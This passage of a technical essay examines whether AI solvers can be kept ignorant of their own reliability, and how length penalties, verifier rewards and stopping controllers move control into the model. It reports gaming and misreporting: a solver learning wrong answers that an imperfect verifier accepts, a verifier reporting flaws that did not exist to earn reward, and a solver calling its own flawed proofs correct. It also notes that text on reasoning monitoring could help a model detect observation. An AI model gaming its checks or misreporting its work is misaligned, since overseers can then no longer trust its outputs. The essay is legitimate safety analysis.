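The last row of the table is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a solver ignorant for safety, because adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than removing discussion of AI did. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had seen very little of how an AI might reason through a high-stakes decision. They still see a use for filtering some text, such as detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

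Feedback from deployment could teach a solver about its reliability more directly. If engineers train it on users' corrections, or on records of which answers turned out wrong, its weights can encode how often it fails at long division, for example. They can prevent this by freezing the solver's weights before release. The next version is harder to protect, because the internet will contain benchmark results, complaints and transcripts from the previous one. Filtering text about AI out of the training data would remove much of this. A solver trained on what remains could still learn from a forum post that some unnamed program is bad at long division, but nothing in the post would link that program to the solver.

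It is harder to prevent reward from teaching a solver to represent its own reliability. Training on the CountDown task rewarded correct answers and formatting, not checking, yet it strengthened a checking mechanism. A designer could avoid reward and train only on prediction, but the model already had a weaker version of the mechanism before this training, and a solver without reinforcement learning would probably be worse at reasoning. Rewarding early stopping as well would further encourage the solver to track its progress.

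| Source | What a solver could learn from it | What a designer can do | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about AI | What AI systems are like and where they fail | Filter it, with little loss of ability in the one test so far | The role of assistant, from training conversations |
| Feedback from deployment | How often its own answers are wrong | Freeze the solver before release | Published results of earlier versions |
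| Reward for right answers | To check its attempts | Train only on prediction, probably with weaker reasoning | Checking learned from ordinary text |
| Its own computation | How the current attempt is going | Nothing, if it is to solve problems | Everything |

The last row shows the limit of what filtering can achieve. A solver that has found a contradiction in its proof has to represent the contradiction to continue sensibly, and a probe could use that representation to predict failure.

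### What would show that a solver is self-ignorant

One successful probe with the right controls is enough to show that a solver carries information about its reliability. It is much harder to show that the solver carries none, because a better probe might succeed where the first one failed. The most an engineer can do is set a limit in advance and show that the amount of any such information is below it.

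For instance, the engineer might require that no probe of a stated kind can exceed an AUROC of 0.55 between attempts at the same problem. In Bulut's reconstruction, the interval around the four-token result ran from 0.466 to 0.527, so that result would meet the requirement. Another of Bulut's tests, which added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens to a prediction based on the question alone, would not meet it. The measurements raised AUROC by 0.026, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.167, and Bulut notes that a result like that can't rule out a moderate effect.

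To test whether the solver uses the information, engineers can alter its internal state, as described at the start, but they need to compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. Lee and colleagues' experiments are a good example because they compare the chosen heads with random ones. A negative result would still apply only to the prompts tested, since four worked examples were enough to change the behaviour of the model that always answered "yes".

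Engineers can test whether a solver has a concept of self by replacing part of its reasoning with text from another solver of similar ability. A self-ignorant solver should continue in the same way whichever solver wrote the text. Many current models would probably fail, since, as noted earlier, they correct an error presented as someone else's but overlook the same error in their own output. Failure might only show that a model treats text differently depending on where it appears in the prompt, so engineers would have to keep the position and format the same. They should also examine the probabilities of the solver's possible answers, since its sampled answers can contradict what those probabilities show.

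It is harder to decide whether to run these tests before or after some fine-tuning. A test run before fine-tuning can miss an ability that a little training would bring out, as the 95.5% detection rate suggests, but fine-tuning can also teach an ability that wasn't there. One way to judge would be to compare how many examples the solver needs to pass with how many a solver trained on filtered text needs. If both need thousands, the fine-tuning probably taught the ability, whereas a solver that needs only ten probably had it already.

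A designer who follows Byrnes's argument can let the solver carry information about its current attempt and test only for a concept of self. This requirement is more reasonable, since a capable solver will almost certainly carry some information about its attempt. It is also harder to check, because nobody can yet label activations as containing "this is me" the way engineers can label millions of answers as right or wrong to train a probe.

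## How training draws the controller and the verifier into the solver

A solver that starts out ignorant of itself may not stay that way. Engineers keep training their systems to give better answers with fewer tokens, and the controller's and verifier's judgements are a convenient training signal. A solver trained on those judgements can learn to make them itself.

### A price on every token

Suppose training gives the solver 1 point for a right answer and deducts λ points for every token it writes. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, give the best stopping rule for this reward. If p is the chance that the answer is right when the solver stops now, the value V of a half-finished run is

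V = max( p , E[V after the next step] − λ × tokens in the next step )

Tokens already written don't affect the decision, because their penalty applies whether or not the solver stops. The solver should stop when p is at least as large as the second term. So it should continue only while the expected rise in its chance of being right, up to the best later stopping point, exceeds the penalty for the tokens needed to get there. This is the value of computation again, with the token penalty built into the reward.

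The earlier prices, 40 units for a right answer and 1 unit for 1,000 tokens, correspond to λ = 1/40,000. The thousand problems then give these rewards:

| What the solver does | Right answers | Tokens | Average reward per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 tokens on every problem | 620 | 1.0 million | 0.595 |
| Writes 8,000 tokens on every problem | 740 | 8.0 million | 0.540 |
| Writes 1,000 on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones | 740 | 3.8 million | 0.645 |

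The last row previously needed a controller to sort the problems. Here the solver has to sort them itself, and it can earn the extra 0.05 only if its weights distinguish the problems where more work is worthwhile from the rest. Whether a problem is "hard" depends on this solver's own record, so the distinction is information about the solver, which it uses to decide when to stop. By the definition used so far, the reward favours a narrow self-model that needs no concept of "me".

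The argument has two weak points. The first is that a surface cue may serve the solver as well as an estimate of its chances of success. If the easy problems in training all happen to be short word problems, the solver can learn to stop early on short word problems. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), a paper on how AI agents decide when to stop acquiring tools, proves that a stopping rule loses reward only at the steps where it chooses wrongly between stopping and continuing, in proportion to what was at stake. The solver therefore loses no reward by relying on a cue that leads to the right choice, even if the cue is a poor indicator of its chances.

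A cue is less likely to be enough when the penalty per token, λ, varies. If 7,000 more tokens raise the chance of a right answer by 0.30, continuing is worthwhile at any λ below about 1/23,000. If they raise it by 0.10, λ must be below 1/70,000. When λ is fixed at 1/40,000, the solver only has to learn to continue on the first kind of problem and stop on the second. When λ varies, it needs a fairly close estimate of each rise, just as an abstention gate needs actual percentages when its users have different stakes. Training one solver to work at several levels of effort therefore pushes it harder towards making a real estimate than training it at a single level.

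Training also may not reach the best policy, because reinforcement learning only makes better-rewarded runs more likely. Ehab and colleagues could calculate their rewards exactly, yet when the penalty for continuing was low, training got stuck on a stopping rule that continued to the end of nearly every run. They had to start with a high penalty and lower it in stages.

The pressure also depends on whether training penalizes token use. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a correct answer the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000, and identifies this as the cause of reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

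### Length penalties and L1

Many developers now add a price. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, uses the reward

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × (1 − α × f(length))

Here f compares a run's length with the lengths of other runs on the same problem, so the shortest right answer gets the highest reward. MetaCtrl's reward similarly gives a bonus for brevity only to right answers, but it changes the weights of a separate controller, while the reward here changes the solver.

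*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a reward for correctness often makes a model perform worse. *PACE* (2026) explains one way this happens. If the penalty is too high for a problem that needs a long solution, even a right answer earns a negative reward, while giving up at once earns zero. With λ = 1/4,000, a 1,000-token attempt at one of the hard problems earns 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 on average, but an attempt at an easy one still earns 0.65. The best policy is then to answer the easy problems and write nothing on the hard ones. A solver can follow that policy only if it can tell the two apart, so even this failure depends on information about what it can do.

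A short answer also doesn't prove that the solver judged the problem easy. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries, warns that a short run may mean either that the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input.

One fix is to adjust the length penalty to the problem's difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on right answers by the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, raised to some power. With a power of 1, a problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts carries a quarter of the full penalty. The trainer calculates this estimate of difficulty from logged results, as an outside controller would. After release nobody supplies it, so the model has to infer the difficulty from the problem to produce the lengths that training favoured.

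Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the budget in the prompt. They added "Think for N tokens" to each training question, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with the reward

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |N − tokens written|

L1-Exact was trained to give correct answers of a target length. A correct answer that misses the target by 200 tokens gets a reward of 0.94, and one that misses it by 3,000 gets 0.1. After 700 training steps, the model was off by about 3% on average on maths problems and by 20% to 40% on other subjects. It had learned to track how much it had written, which requires information about the current run but no estimate of its chance of success.

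Training for another 120 steps with a different reward produced L1-Max, which treats N as an upper limit. A right answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and the reward rises to 1 for right answers at least 1,667 tokens shorter. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the same model trained without length limits, often with as few as half the tokens L1-Exact used. Aggarwal and Welleck say it does this by adjusting the length of its output to the difficulty of the problem, which is what a controller does.

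L1 also scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing, the outside method from *s1*, at limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens. Budget forcing cuts the reasoning off at the limit, often mid-step, whereas L1 could plan for the space it had. The gap shows how much a tight limit can hurt a solver that isn't told about it. It is weaker evidence about better controllers, since budget forcing ignores the content of the reasoning.

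In a later comparison by another group, L1's training method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output from 8,379 to 6,207 tokens, but accuracy fell from 58.6% to 55.2%. At least one developer quickly adopted the approach. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact reward and about 100 with the maximum reward, for five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

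Training hasn't made outside controllers redundant, though. Ehab and colleagues added a separate stopping rule to a model that its developers had already trained for brevity with their heaviest length penalty. The rule still improved the trade-off between length and accuracy, so training had moved only part of the controller's job into the model.

### Training on the value of a computation

De Sabbata and colleagues tried in 2024 to train a model to value its own reasoning. They worked with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. For a question x with the correct answer y, the reward for a chain of reasoning z was

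reward = log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − 0.1 × length of z

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability the model itself assigns to the right answer. No separate model judges the reasoning, and De Sabbata and colleagues present having "no external controller" as an advantage of the method.

In each of five rounds, the model wrote four chains per question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with above-average rewards. They compared chains only for the same question, so the second term, which reflects what the model could do without reasoning, was the same for all four and never affected which chains they kept. In effect, training favoured chains that led confidently to the right answer in few words, which is close to an ordinary length penalty.

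Compared with STaR, which trains only on chains that reached the right answer, the reward cut output by 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger one. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger, though both pairs of 95% confidence intervals overlap. To see whether the models had learned to adapt or just to write less, the researchers classed a question as easy if the model could answer it without reasoning.

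| Model | Trained with | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions | Reduction on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | STaR | 195 | 128 | 34% |
| Llama, 3 billion | Value-of-computation reward | 145 | 72 | 50% |
| Llama, 8 billion | STaR | 202 | 130 | 36% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Value-of-computation reward | 139 | 89 | 36% |

The smaller model learned to adapt more, while the larger one only became briefer, by about the same proportion on both kinds of question. This is early evidence that the reward can move a controller's job into the solver, though it may not always do so.

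### Reasoning and control in one stream of text

Ha, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking*, kept reasoning and control in separate passages but trained one model to write both. In their method, MERA, a reasoning model first worked until it wrote a turning word such as "wait" or "alternatively". A separate 70-billion-parameter model, acting as the controller, then assessed the reasoning so far and suggested what to do next, and the reasoning model carried on from there. They then fine-tuned the reasoning model to write both parts itself, using the resulting texts with labels that marked which passages were reasoning and which were control.

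A final round of reinforcement learning scored each control passage on its format and on its similarity to a reference passage, as judged by GPT-4o. Ha and colleagues applied the updates only to the words in control passages. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over five maths benchmarks rose from 71.2% to 76.0%, and the average output fell from 7,488 to 4,680 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, the model wrote 17 control sentences per problem, down from 44, but they were more than twice as long.

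Ha and colleagues also tested their original arrangement, in which a separate helper model writes the control passages at run time. It took 763 seconds per question on one maths benchmark, while the combined model took 171 seconds and was 3.1 points more accurate. They conclude that control works better inside the model. But the helper in their data-construction process had ten times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter solver, so the comparison may mostly reflect how slow a large helper is to run. MetaCtrl's 4-billion-parameter controller cut total time per problem by about half or more.

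The experiment nevertheless shows how easily an outside controller can become part of the solver. Engineers only have to save the controller's output and fine-tune the solver on it.

### When the verifier's verdict is the reward

A similar argument applies to a verifier. Suppose the solver earns 1 point when the verifier accepts its answer. At 1,000 tokens, the solver gets 20% of the hard problems right. If it writes up to eight drafts in its reasoning and submits the first one the verifier would accept, it succeeds 83% of the time, the same rate as the earlier loop with a perfect verifier. With λ = 1/40,000, this policy earns about 0.73 per problem, compared with 0.175 for submitting a single draft. The solver has to predict the verifier's verdict on each draft to do this, so the reward favours a solver that has learned to reproduce the verifier's judgement.

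Training on an imperfect verifier's rewards also reinforces the wrong answers it accepts. If the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, the solver's average reward on the hard problems is 0.28. Learning to solve half of them would raise that to 0.55, while finding a style of wrong answer that the verifier accepts 80% of the time would raise it to 0.80. The solver doesn't need a model of the verifier to find such a style, since training reinforces any answer that passes, whatever the reason. A formal verifier such as Lean, whose verdicts were used to train AlphaProof, removes this second pressure because it accepts no invalid proofs, but it leaves the first in place.

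The clearest case is *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a system that writes proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it for matching their scores. But the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and reporting flaws that didn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws were real. With this check added to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of the scores didn't change.

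DeepSeek then trained the solver with the verifier's score as the reward. As noted earlier, the solver tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier found flaws. To fix this, DeepSeek made the solver write an assessment of each proof after the proof itself, and split the reward:

reward = 0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

The accuracy term is high only if the solver's score for its own proof is close to the verifier's and the flaws it lists are real. If the listed flaws are real, the rewards are:

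| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A solver that proves 20% of the problems it attempts and always claims success earns 0.20 on average. If it judged each proof correctly, it would earn 0.39. Without the requirement to name real flaws, it could earn 0.34 by calling every proof worthless.

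DeepSeek describes its aim as making the model "explicitly aware of its reward function", which is nearly the opposite of a self-ignorant solver. The solver's judgement of its own work also controls what it does. In one mode, it keeps revising a proof until it gives itself full marks or runs out of rounds. When it chose the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, the chosen proofs were much better than average, though the same model also did the final scoring. A much larger search solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the best proofs from that search.

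The weights merged along with the roles. Each round of solver training began from the verifier's weights, and later verifiers began from a version that combined solving and verifying. In the last two rounds, labels from the system's own verification replaced human labels. DeepSeek says these agreed well with expert judgements, but any kind of error that both roles overlook would be hard to detect with that verification alone.

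### Claude's move away from fixed budgets

Anthropic has made a similar change in a commercial product. With older Claude models, customers set a fixed number of thinking tokens for each request, which is the simplest kind of outside budget. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls these manual budgets legacy and says that Claude now "decides for itself whether to think and how much". Customers can choose an effort level, from low to max, but the guide describes it as soft guidance.

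Amazon also sells access to Claude, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and other older models still require a fixed thinking budget. Opus 4.6 still accepts fixed budgets, though they are being phased out, and Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and several others reject them. The guide says adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget but gives no figures. The claim is plausible because a fixed budget sets the same limit for easy and hard requests. It doesn't show whether adaptive thinking would beat a learned outside controller, which a designer of self-ignorant solvers would want to know.

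For long tasks, Anthropic also shows the model its remaining budget. Its guide *Task budgets* describes a countdown that the server inserts into the conversation and only the model receives. In the guide's example, a security audit starts with 100,000 tokens. The countdown drops to 95,000 after the model's initial thinking and first command, to 88,200 after the command's output and more thinking, and to 81,000 after the final report. The countdown is meant to help the model prioritize and finish in an orderly way, but it is only advisory. A separate hard limit cuts off the output if necessary.

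If the budget is clearly too small, Claude may decline the task, cut it down sharply or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic's example is 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. To respond like this, the model must compare the budget in its input with some estimate of how much work the task would take it. Its behaviour then depends on information about itself, namely how much longer it can run. The model acts on this information even when it is wrong. The same guide warns that if customers miscount the remaining tokens, the countdown drops too fast and Claude finishes earlier than it needs to.

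OpenAI has been less consistent, withdrawing its GPT-5 router for many users but not all. Two companies are too few to show what the industry will do.

### Gwern's argument that agents beat tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen gave a general reason to expect this. A tool AI only computes answers for people to use, whereas an agent AI also chooses actions. Gwern argued that agents would win commercially, because a system that waits for people to make each decision is slower and less useful. Gwern also argued that agents would compute better answers, because deciding how long to compute, what to look at or which data to learn from is itself an action, and a system can learn to make these decisions well only if it is allowed to make them. If so, developers who only want a more accurate tool will tend to build an agent.

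The results above support part of this argument. In the table, a system that decides how long to work on each problem earns a higher reward than one that treats all problems alike, but the rewards don't depend on what makes the decision. A self-ignorant solver with a good controller can reach 0.645, just as a solver that controls itself can, and the pair is an agent in Gwern's sense if the self-controlling solver is. The argument therefore shows that control is worth having, but to show that control will end up in the solver's own weights, it also needs the premise that control works better or more efficiently there.

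MERA's speed and L1's lead over budget forcing give that premise some support, but both were measured against poor alternatives. MERA was compared with a very large helper, and L1 with a method that simply cuts the reasoning off. Better external controllers have appeared since.

### Freezing the solver

The most direct way to resist the pressure is to train only the parts around the solver. Ehab and colleagues copied the last two layers of a frozen model, added an output that gives the probability of stopping, and trained only the copy and the new output. The resulting stopping rule runs at the end of each paragraph, and it shortened the reasoning by 20% to 60% with little loss of accuracy. They also proved that stopping at a fixed level of confidence can be arbitrarily many times worse than the best rule, because two unfinished runs that are equally likely to be right now may have very different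 chances of being right if they continue.

Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, built on this with a method called BELT. A small network reads the frozen solver's activations at intervals and predicts four things:

- whether the answer would be right if the solver stopped now
- whether it would be right if the solver ran to its natural end
- whether some later stopping point would give a right answer
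- whether the present answer matches the one at the natural end

A simple weighted rule then uses these four predictions to decide whether to stop or continue. The predictions don't depend on the price of a token, so engineers can set a new price by refitting the rule without retraining the network. For five prices on one solver, this took about 55 times less GPU training time than OS-Pruner, which trains a separate version for each price.

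On five maths benchmarks outside its training data, BELT saved 41% of the tokens for one solver and 51% for another without losing accuracy. It also worked on programming and text-adventure tasks, although it was trained only on mathematics. Ni and colleagues took these savings from the best trade-offs in the test results, so engineers who must choose settings in advance should expect somewhat smaller savings. When the settings were chosen on separate data, BELT still did better than the version of OS-Pruner that uses one network for all prices.

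*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) also trains a stopping rule with a frozen reader, without needing to know which actions are correct. It rewards the rule for stopping as soon as the partial reasoning leads to the same action as the full reasoning, and discounts the reward at each checkpoint. With a discount of 0.9, waiting for one more checkpoint is worthwhile only if the chance of agreement rises by at least a ninth, for example from 80% to 89%.

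*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tried dozens of outside stopping rules on two reasoning models and found none that improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. The rules that saved tokens lost between 0.9 and 47.5 points of accuracy. Requiring a rule to both save tokens and improve accuracy is stricter than requiring it to save tokens without losing accuracy, and the samples were small. One rule, a drift alarm, lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 74.5% on the smaller model, a difference of three answers out of 110. The results are a warning that a simple rule can badly hurt accuracy, but they don't contradict the BELT findings.

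These controllers exist mainly for economic reasons. Ehab and colleagues object to retraining the solver because this is expensive and can harm its performance on other kinds of task. An outside controller is the cheap option for someone using another developer's open model, but the company that trained the model may find it cheaper still to add a length penalty to the reinforcement learning it is already doing. Both approaches can therefore continue, though the companies with the most capable solvers have the stronger reason to move control into the solver.

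Freezing the solver also preserves whatever it had already learned. The solvers in these experiments had all been trained on long reasoning, and BELT works only because their activations contain information about how a run is likely to end. Engineers can also select for a solver that represents its own prospects if they compare several candidates and keep the one whose activations give the controller the best predictions. Consequence-invariant training closes a similar loophole by banning the selection of networks by their results after release.

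### Masking, hiding and leaving verdicts out of training

Masking, or computing training updates only on the controller's words, protects the solver when the controller has separate weights, as in MetaCtrl. In MERA, one network writes both the control and the reasoning, so an update computed on the control words still changes the weights that produce the mathematics. Masking there determines what training optimizes, but it doesn't separate the controller from the solver.

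Hiding budgets and verdicts is an easy way to keep messages about the solver out of its input. But L1's lead of 20 to 25 points suggests that hiding them can hurt performance when budgets are tight and the controller can only cut the solver off. Designers could perhaps recover some of that loss by training several solvers, each to write at one length, then freezing them and letting a router choose among them. No solver would need to be told its budget, though each would still have learned to fit its work to a length.

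Hiding a verdict from the solver's input also achieves little if the verdict is still the reward. In the argument about eight drafts, the solver never reads the verifier's judgement, yet training favours a solver that can predict it. Only a rule against training the solver on signals from the outside parts prevents this. Of the four rules, this one would weaken solvers most, since DeepSeekMath-V2 and AlphaProof owe much of their strength to training on verdicts.

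The alternative is to use verdicts only to choose among the solver's attempts, as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do. In the earlier example with a perfect verifier, this took 1.7 million tokens for the 400 hard problems. A frozen solver would use about as many tokens on each later set of 400 similar problems, while a solver trained on the verdicts might need fewer attempts each time.
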